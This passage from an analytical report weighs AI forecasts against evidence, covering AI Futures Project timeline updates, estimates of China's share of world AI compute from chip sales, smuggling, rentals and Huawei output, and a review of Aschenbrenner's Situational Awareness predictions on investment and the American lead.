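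The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier still (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The large change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of AI 2027. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow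 down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this acceleration a probability below 4%. How much AI was speeding up research had been one of the measures behind schedule in February, but by November it was the main reason to expect the scenario's dates to hold. Some of the change may come from better measurement, since METR's report gave them new evidence about Anthropic.

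The February grade was a fair summary of 2025 but a poor basis for projecting the rest of the scenario, in which progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Growth in Dean's compute forecast also speeds up, with only 9% of it projected for the first nine months, which were 27% of the forecast period. A small early error could therefore become very large by the end, or disappear.

Compute sales stayed close to the forecast while the group moved its expected date for advanced AI several years later and then earlier again. The number of chips evidently had little effect on those dates.

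The November forecast could be as premature as the February grade, because it relies heavily on one report about one company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should be shorter but puts the chance of AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also complains that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal progress.

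## Estimates of China's AI compute and why they disagree

Chip sales are useful for checking AI 2027's figure for the world's AI compute, but they are a poor guide to China's share. Europe 2031, using Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips, puts that share at about 5% measured in H100e and 11.5% measured in gigawatts. Other estimates from 2026 put it at 10% or 14%. Some of the disagreement comes from the units used, and most of the rest comes from whether the estimates include smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

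### Why 5% can also be 11%

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips equalled 15 million H100s and needed over 10 GW. If they needed exactly 10 GW, China's 5% share of computing would be 750,000 H100e and its 11.5% share of power would be 1.15 GW. That is about 650 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,610 for everyone else. On these figures, Chinese-owned chips do about 40% as much computing per watt as the rest, which is close to the gap between Huawei's Horinger campus and Microsoft's Atlanta site.

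Part of the reason is that Huawei lacks access to the best factories. American export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and denser chips generally do more calculations with the same electricity. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, but the extra switches and optical connections also use power.

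Nvidia's chips explain much of the rest. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, more than the 1.25 million Ascend chips they got from Huawei. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American limit on chip speed. It has about 15% of an H100's computing speed, so all 1.5 million amount to only 224,000 H100e. But it draws more than half as much power as an H100, so China's share in gigawatts overstates how much training China can do. The H20 also has plenty of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving users, so China's share in H100e understates how many users it can serve.

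The 5% also leaves some chips out. It is about 1.0 million of the 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million by then, so the 5% appears to exclude smuggled chips. Huawei is also the only Chinese chip designer in Epoch AI's sales data. ChinaTalk counts nine others, including Alibaba and Cambricon, which together had supplied about 204,000 H100e.

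### Counting chips and counting work

For ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria tried to add up every source of chips as of early 2026:

| Source | H100e | Range | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China's share of early Nvidia sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | Undetected smuggling |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Speed of Huawei's chips |
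| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Who the tenants are |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The total is 14% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. Without the rented chips it falls to 1.8 million, or 9%.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute from how its chips are used. Nick Corvino estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He raised this to 431,000 because chips that serve users are idle for part of the day, then added 128,000 for training. He assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or waiting between training runs. Dividing about 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e.

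The agreement between Corvino and Zakaria is weak confirmation, even though they did not compare notes until both had finished. Corvino's estimate depends heavily on the share of chips he assumes are working, and would be 5.6 million at 10% or 1.9 million at 30%. He also seems to allow for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that stand idle overnight or between training runs. The work needs only about 271,000 H100e on average, and dividing that by his assumed 20% gives 1.4 million.

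A reader of Zakaria's article pointed out an official Chinese figure of 1,590,000 petaflops for the end of 2025. It is apparently unclear from the speech it comes from whether the figure refers to 16-bit or 8-bit calculations. It equals about 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit precision, or 800,000 at 8-bit. The higher number is close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

### Customs records

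Epoch AI's estimate of 10%, derived from customs records and estimates of domestic production, is twice China's share in the ownership data. Smuggling probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than exporters have to hide them from Malaysian customs. Chinese records can therefore include chips shipped in violation of American rules.

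Not every chip can be identified from customs records, because the forms often describe a server without naming its processors. The American nonprofit C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips travelling through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. That is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap alone. Customs records also count a chip in Johor as Malaysian even if a Chinese company uses it.

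### The Horinger campus

Satellite images are better evidence of what Huawei's chips achieve in practice. Workers began clearing the Horinger site in October 2023. The first AI building was running in June 2025, and two more were running by August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the three buildings have 81,000 H100e, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

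The 7% figure compares Horinger with Colossus 2, so it isn't a national share. China would need about 23 campuses like Horinger to hold 1.9 million H100e, and it may well have many smaller ones that nobody has surveyed. Images cannot confirm the reported 76% rack occupancy used in the estimate. If the racks were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e, or 9% of Colossus 2.

The planned expansion would widen the gap between measurements in gigawatts and in H100e. Epoch AI expects the sixth building, due in early 2028, to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or 274 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 on the campus today. The building will use Huawei's new Ascend 950, which does 8-bit calculations at about half the speed of an H100, compared with about three quarters for the older 910C. If Huawei fills other sites with the 950, China's share will grow faster in gigawatts than in H100e.

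### Company spending

Projected spending is another rough check. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the five big American hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion in 2026 and China's four main technology companies about $102 billion, or 12% of the combined total.

A dollar buys less computing in China, though. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's best Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 is 3.4 times as fast per dollar. If the Chinese companies bought only Ascend chips and both groups spent the same proportion of their money on chips, China's 12% of the money would buy just under 4% of the computing capacity.

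The true figure is probably higher, because these companies also use Nvidia chips. The spending totals leave out Chinese start-ups and state-funded data centres, and when a Chinese company rents chips, their cost appears in the owner's accounts. Spending can also overstate compute, because black-market Nvidia chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price.

### How many chips did Huawei make?

Forecasts of Huawei's output have differed by far more than ordinary forecasting error:

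| Year | Ascend chips | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 200,000 | Letter from a US congressman, July 2025 |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI's later estimate |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Huawei's reported expectation |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 2026 | 240,000 | The part of Epoch AI's estimate that uses Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory |

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, used the lowest figure to argue against selling H20s to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, that figure was based on the assumption that SMIC would make no more in 2025 than it had in 2024. It also covered only SMIC's production. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled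 in. If Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 is roughly right, Huawei had about four times as many chips available to sell as Moolenaar's figure suggested. His figure may have been much closer to the number of chips made entirely in China.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 matches the 1.5 million chips that Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The two figures are not independent, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's reported plan to make 750,000 of one chip model. Epoch AI did check whether Huawei could get enough memory. It concluded that those 750,000 chips use a slower type of memory that China can make in quantity, and that another 430,000 chips use up the foreign stockpile and the memory smuggled in 2025.

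The 1.5 million chips equal a quarter of Nvidia's expected 5.9 million but provide less than 4% as much computing capacity (880,000 H100e against 23 million). Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, the share reaches only 6%. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would be about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output would reach 12–18 million H100e in 2030, still well below Nvidia's expected output for 2028.

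Some of the strongest claims about Huawei also depend on which memory the counted chips use. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase from 880,000 H100e would be 88 million, several times Nvidia's output in 2026. The claim holds only for chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, where Epoch AI puts Nvidia nearly 200 times ahead in 2026.

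### Licensed and smuggled chips

According to Zakaria, half of the compute inside China came from foreign suppliers, so China's share depends on trade as well as Huawei. American approval of H200 sales has added less compute than headlines suggested. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that suppliers had delivered no H200s by May and very few by July.

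Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and stopped shipping them. At about $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. That many chips would increase the compute in China by about a third, but they would have cost about $15 billion, about six times the sales Nvidia recorded. Either most of them reached Hong Kong by some other route or the figure is much too high.

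Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e were diverted. Two cases account for about 90% of this, one involving Supermicro servers and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI then adjusts this total for false allegations and undetected cases. It also makes a separate estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by what each might sell. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, and combining them gives 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

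The detection rate largely determines the result. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about 25% of diverted chips but allows for 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median is higher than Zakaria's 452,000 mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's fast Blackwell models. Both estimates build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so they share some assumptions. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single indictment.

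### Rented and idle chips

In April, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's compute. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered the estimate to a fifth for November 2026, or about 1.2 million H100e. Rented chips are in larger clusters, so they make up a third of what Chinese companies can use to train their most advanced models. About 94% of the overseas capacity that ChinaTalk could trace to likely Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia.

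If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of China's total supply, the total is about 6 million, more than double the April estimate. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would account for less than a third of that increase. In its new model, ChinaTalk must therefore assume large additions from other sources or count the existing stock differently. ChinaTalk describes the numbers as illustrative.

There is even less evidence about idle capacity. The 76% occupancy at Horinger means that about a quarter of the racks are empty, whereas Corvino's 10–30% is a guess at how many installed or purchased chips are in use. Idle chips, unlike empty racks, do not reduce China's stock of chips. If Corvino's range is right, Chinese companies could do much more computing without buying more chips, provided the idle ones are in usable clusters.

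### Forecasts from companies with a stake

Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants the US government to restrict. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two futures. In one, the US government stops chip smuggling, offshore access to chips, and distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), and American models lead by 12–24 months in 2028. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open or relaxes its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

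Anthropic's best evidence is Huawei's output, which it puts at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimates broadly support this. But low domestic production shows only that China needs foreign chips. Anthropic's conclusion depends on how many of those chips tighter enforcement would stop, which the paper doesn't estimate. It cites a study in which stronger controls leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. The customs-based shares of 72% and 10% already give a ratio of about 7, so the two futures may differ less in compute than they seem to.

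Estimating the lead in months requires another assumption. In ChinaTalk's model of the November 2026 rule on rented chips, stopping each additional 10% of China's rented compute would delay its training capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping all of it would add about a year to the lead in compute, and less to the lead in model quality. Heffernan also cites an Institute for Progress calculation in which a 16-fold advantage in training compute gives a lead of about 13 months if there is no distillation. Both results fit the lower end of Anthropic's range better than the upper end.

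Nvidia has an interest in selling to China, although its sales there were only about 2% of its data centre revenue in the latest quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* cites media reports that the White House based the decision partly on claimed improvements in Huawei's chips. Moolenaar replied that Huawei owed those improvements to illegally obtained foreign parts, and that its next chip would be a step backwards, which was true of the Ascend 950's 8-bit speed.

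Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that the best case for Huang's position concerns whole systems rather than single chips. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. Its best Ascend 950 may also match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters a lot for serving users. Export controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, and these developers find faults that Huawei can fix. However, Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the figures needed to judge its largest systems. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

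A memory shortage is limiting Huawei's output in 2026, so it could probably sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia's were available. This weakens Huang's argument, which depends on Huawei being short of customers. Beijing's limits on American chips also protect Huawei, whatever Washington allows. The argument is more convincing for the years after 2028, when memory should be less scarce and better software could win Huawei more customers. In a 2025 discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one participant expected China to remain well behind in 2027 but gave it a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. Doing so would probably require China to make its own advanced lithography machines.

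### The range the evidence supports

For the end of 2025, most of the disagreement disappears once the estimates count the same chips:

| Chips counted as China's | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported or made in China | 1.0–1.2 million | 5–6% |
| All chips located in China | 1.9 million (1.5–2.8 million) | 9% (7–14%) |
| All chips available to Chinese companies | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 14% (9–24%) |

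The middle row adds Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to the 1.2 million and is the fairest comparison with a projection of compute share by location. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points to the share measured in gigawatts, raising it from 11.5% to about 15% of the world total. That is already the share that Europe 2031 assumes for 2031.

The share of the world's AI compute located in China, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), probably fell slightly in 2026. If smuggling matched its 2025 level, smuggled chips, Huawei's output and the licensed H200s would bring China's stock to about 3.4 million H100e, or 8% of the roughly 42 million likely worldwide by December. Without any smuggling, the share would be 7%. ChinaTalk's November figures imply about 11%.

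The US government could narrow these ranges most easily by publishing how many of the licensed chips suppliers shipped and by requiring cloud companies to report their Chinese customers. The new rental rule should produce some of that information, since it treats data centres that refuse to identify their customers as possible violators. Inspections would help estimate smuggling. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's servers, it found about 86,000 of the 136,000 processors the company had imported. Several Chinese chip designers plan to list their shares, and their prospectuses could replace guesses about shipments. The most useful number for Huawei would be the amount of high-bandwidth memory its Chinese suppliers deliver each quarter.

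## Situational Awareness: forecasts of investment and of an American lead

Situational Awareness, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, forecast both enormous spending on AI and a large American lead. Spending has risen faster than he expected, but the lead is much smaller than he forecast. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best models trail the American ones by months rather than years.

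Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI for about a year before it fired him. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that governments and investors were not ready for it. Fortune (2026) reports that "Situational Awareness" became the investment thesis of his hedge fund, which has more than $1.5 billion under management. He therefore profits when investors adopt his view, but that hardly affects a test of his spending forecasts, because the results come from other companies' accounts.

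### The forecasts for 2026

In section *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimated the world's AI investment at about $150 billion in 2024. He expected it to roughly double every year, to about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He expected the largest training cluster to grow about 3.2-fold a year, because a few leading laboratories would take a growing share of the world's chips. He described all these numbers as rough.

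| Measure | Forecast for 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| World AI investment | About $500 billion | Over $515 billion by four companies in nine months, for all purposes |
| AI chips shipped | Tens of millions of H100e | About 11 million H100e in the first half |
| Largest cluster | About 1 million H100e and 1 GW | About 1.2 million H100e at Colossus 2 |
| AI revenue of one large company | $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | $47 billion a year at Anthropic in May |

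The chip forecast is too vague to be much of a test, since 20 million and 90 million would both fit it.

### What the companies said they would spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which was therefore about $250 billion.

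| Year | Expected | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least $180 billion (Aschenbrenner, mid-2024) | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | About $320 billion (company guidance) | $380 billion (five companies) |
| 2026 | At least $640 billion (January), $720–740 billion (October) | Over $515 billion by the end of September |

The first two rows are loose comparisons. Aschenbrenner's minimum for 2024 includes only Amazon's cloud business, while the $250 billion also covers Amazon's warehouses. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives the $380 billion for 2025, which covers the five largest American technology companies, one more than the guidance. But the four companies in the guidance probably exceeded it that year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian report based on the Financial Times, puts their investment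 in the third quarter of 2025 at $113 billion, well above the $80 billion a quarter that the guidance implied.

The record for 2026 is clearer. Between January and October, Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, Google from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion, and Meta from $115–135 billion to $135–145 billion. Microsoft cut its plan in October from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. To reach the bottom of the October range, the four companies need to spend $205 billion in the fourth quarter, slightly less than in the third. If they do, the year's total will be at least an eighth above what they indicated in January.

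Not all of this money goes into AI. AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) describes about $730 billion as going into data centres, but that figure is the four companies' entire capital expenditure. A stricter test counts only the increase since 2024, as if none of the $250 billion they spent that year had been for AI. The increase is about $480 billion, nearly the $500 billion that Aschenbrenner forecast for the whole world. Some of it may be for things other than AI, but the calculation also leaves out every other investor. SpaceX, for example, planned to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. World AI investment in 2026 is almost certainly well above the forecast.

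Aschenbrenner also thought investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that hyperscalers could spend up to $1.163 trillion that year. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* finds that American spending on data centres, computers and software already exceeds $1 trillion at an annual rate, or about 3.5% of GDP. That total includes office computers and ordinary business software, so it does not show that the forecast came true early.

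### Investment without the revenue

Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to motivate this spending. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. He supposed that a company such as Google or Microsoft would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and keep doubling every six months, reaching $100 billion by mid-2026. Tenfold growth takes 20 months at that pace, so the company would reach $100 billion in autumn 2026, slightly later than he forecast.

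Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's survey of the industry, lists annualised revenue of $47 billion for Anthropic in May 2026 and $25 billion for OpenAI in February, and estimates about $15 billion for Google's Gemini. Together, the three total less than Aschenbrenner expected of one company. Still, his forecast may be only months early. If Anthropic's revenue doubled again in the six months after May, it would reach $94 billion in November.

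The hyperscalers have paid for the construction with money from their other businesses and, increasingly, with debt. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of -$45.2 billion, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. LaC News24 reports that the three companies, together with Microsoft and Oracle, issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. Wachter and Wachter warn that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their investment.

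Aschenbrenner foresaw that investment would run ahead of revenue. But he expected the largest bond sales to come after a company had reached $100 billion of AI revenue, and the borrowing came earlier. His forecast of $2 trillion for 2028 therefore depends on how long lenders will wait for revenue, which is a weaker basis than revenue companies already have.

### Clusters of a million chips

The forecast for the largest cluster was accurate for 2026. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e and Abilene about 1.02 million. In mid-2025 the forecast would have looked too high, because the largest training runs that companies had acknowledged used 100,000 to 150,000 chips, compared with about 300,000 on Aschenbrenner's trend line. Part of the difference between the two results is real growth. The rest may come from comparing single training runs with whole sites, since a company can split a site's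 chips among several jobs. Nobody has confirmed a training run on a million chips.

Aschenbrenner forecast a 2028 cluster with 10 million H100e, drawing 10 GW. The largest Stargate site due by the end of that year, in New Mexico, has a planned 1.75 GW of IT power. Newer chips narrow the gap somewhat because they use less power per H100e. Aschenbrenner assumed 1 kilowatt per H100e, but Epoch AI's figures for the Shackelford County site imply about 0.4 kilowatts, so 10 million H100e would need about 4 GW. He also noted that companies might learn to spread one training run over many sites, in which case the size of the largest site would matter less.

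### A lead with a condition attached

Aschenbrenner thought America's advantage would come from its methods as well as its money and chips. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, he wrote that he expected American laboratories to be "years ahead" by default. If they could protect their methods, this lead would be worth having 10 to 100 times as much compute. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he explained why he expected open models to struggle. The leading laboratories had published their techniques until about 2022, so newcomers could use them too. Now that the laboratories had stopped publishing, he wrote, "open source will have a much harder time competing."

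Aschenbrenner thought the AI laboratories were failing to protect their methods, and predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he argued that China could match American models by stealing algorithms and building power plants faster than the United States.

Situational Awareness's forecast of an American lead is difficult to refute because it depends on keeping American secrets from China. A narrow gap could be attributed to theft and a wide one to good security. The best evidence is therefore how Chinese companies caught up. The known explanations are mostly their own research, published work and the outputs of American models, though theft that never became public could also have contributed.

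In Aschenbrenner's trends, training compute grows about 3.2-fold a year and algorithms become about 3.2 times as efficient, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the predicted advantage of 10 to 100 times amounts to a lead of one to two years.

### Three months or seven

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a much smaller gap. Using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, he calculated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The lag was longer in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Aschenbrenner's trends, effective compute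 grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.8-fold in seven.

An analyst calculates such a gap by taking an open model's score, finding the first closed model that scored as well, and counting the months between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index, a gap of 3.4 months. On the same index, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024. The gap is smallest on the day an open model comes out, so if no better open model had appeared for four months after GLM-5.2, open models would by then have been 7.4 months behind.

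Epoch AI also measures the gap between open and closed models in points on its index of model capability. From January to May 2026, it found an average gap of eight points, equivalent to four months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap in months depends on how fast closed models are improving. If they improved twice as fast, the same eight points would equal only two months, although open models would be just as far behind in capability.

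Public tests make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the nine with public data, but eight to ten months on the eight with private data. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and companies trying to catch up have a strong incentive to do so.

The cybersecurity gap is more convincing because government testers found something similar. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capabilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out about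 four months earlier.

Benchmarks may also miss part of what users value. Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next* (2026), a newsletter on open models, compares them with Anthropic's coding agent as it was in December 2025, when it suddenly impressed programmers. No open model had matched it five to six months later, and the newsletter expected the gap to last 12 months or more. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since taken first place in a public ranking for building website interfaces. That is a narrower skill than working through a large codebase, so the 12-month estimate could still be right.

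The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three. On his measure, China is at most three months behind the United States, and the gap could be smaller if a Chinese company has a better model whose weights it has not released.

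### Why ten times the compute may buy only months

American companies split the national total among themselves, but even between individual laboratories, a large advantage in compute has produced a fairly small lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies Z.ai (then usually called Zhipu) and MiniMax combined. In 2026, Z.ai matched an Anthropic model in cybersecurity with a lag of about four months.

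Suppose a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute but knows the same techniques. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for both, the follower will reach the leader's present level in 12 months. If the follower can also save two thirds of its compute by learning from the leader's models, its disadvantage falls from 10-fold to 3.3-fold and its lag falls to about six months. The saving is invented, but the example shows why a large advantage in chips can amount to a lead of only months when the whole field is moving quickly.

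Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, considers three ways for a follower to save compute. The first is to invent better methods, as DeepSeek has done. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay much higher salaries, and some inventions work better at large scale. Ho therefore doubts that followers will innovate faster than leaders.

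Copying methods is easier than inventing them. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. However, leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Leaders also keep improving while followers train new models.

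Ho finds the strongest case for the third method, training on the outputs of a better model. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a mathematics test. A model less than a twentieth of its size, trained on R1's answers, scored 83.9%. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the smaller model scored only 33.8%, compared with R1's 71.5%, so some abilities are much harder to transfer than others. Ho guesses that a follower can cut its compute several-fold this way, but not tenfold.

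Interconnects disagrees. It argues that training on American models' outputs contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, and that Chinese companies are simply very good at building models. If Ho is right, American companies could widen their lead by restricting access to their models, but if Interconnects is right, doing so would not slow Moonshot much.

Released weights narrow the gap further. When a company publishes a model, others can use it or build on it without paying for the original training, though they still need chips to run it. Chinese developers did this with American models first. Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-34B had nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2.

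### Where chips still count

Running models for users is the clearest case. If the United States and China had equally good models and used the same proportion of their chips to run them, then with shares of 72% and 10% the United States could serve about seven times as many users, or run seven times as many AI agents. The difference would matter to a company that wants thousands of agents to work on one problem.

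Some of these agents do AI research. Ho wrote in April that the leaders' advantage from running more of the best models on their own research was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. By November, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. If the leaders gain more from using AI in research than their followers do, the gap in capability could widen even if everyone's share of chips stayed the same.

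The AI Futures Project's scenario put China three to six months behind, which so far is closer to the evidence than Aschenbrenner's "years ahead", although the group gave compute a larger role than he did. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed models will pull ahead in one area, where companies can train them directly on user feedback. A company with more chips can serve more users and so collect more of that feedback.

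### Models that nobody outside can test

A defender of Aschenbrenner could reply that these comparisons leave out the best American models. Raschka's three-month gap, for example, is measured against the best *public* closed models. If an American laboratory released a model five months after finishing it, a Chinese laboratory released its own after one month, and the public gap was three months, the gap between the finished models would be seven months. These delays are hypothetical, and outsiders rarely know the real ones.

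Withholding a model also prevents rivals from training on its outputs, so it could lengthen the lead as well as hide it. Three months is therefore probably the minimum for the American lead. Withholding does not support a lead of years, because a laboratory would have to keep its best model private for most of a year to reach even the low end of Aschenbrenner's range. It also does not support the prediction about open models, which concerned models that anyone could download.

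### Why the scorecards disagree

Several people have graded the essay, and they disagree about its worst mistake. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a favourable review, credits him with seeing before most of the industry that electricity would be a tighter limit than chips, and with predicting that models would soon master a hard benchmark. A numerical audit from June 2025 found investment and chip production on schedule but revenue several months late. A review from March 2026 called revenue his clearest miss. A scorecard published a few months later said his clearest miss was on open models, because the best of them were only three to six months behind.

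Timing explains some of this. The March review gave $60 billion as the highest available estimate of one company's AI revenue, while other counts put the leading laboratories at $20–25 billion each. Anthropic reached $47 billion by May. The audit tested only the essay's numbers, so it could not have shown a failure in the geopolitical argument.

The graders also disagreed about what the prediction about open models meant. Aschenbrenner is still right if he meant only that the very best models would be closed, but wrong if he meant that open models would fall far behind. The scorecard that marked him wrong used the second reading because his case for secrecy depends on it. If anyone can download a model nearly as good a few months later, locking down the laboratories only delays a rival. The verdict would be reopened if the gap between closed and open models grew beyond about 18 months for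 two generations in a row.

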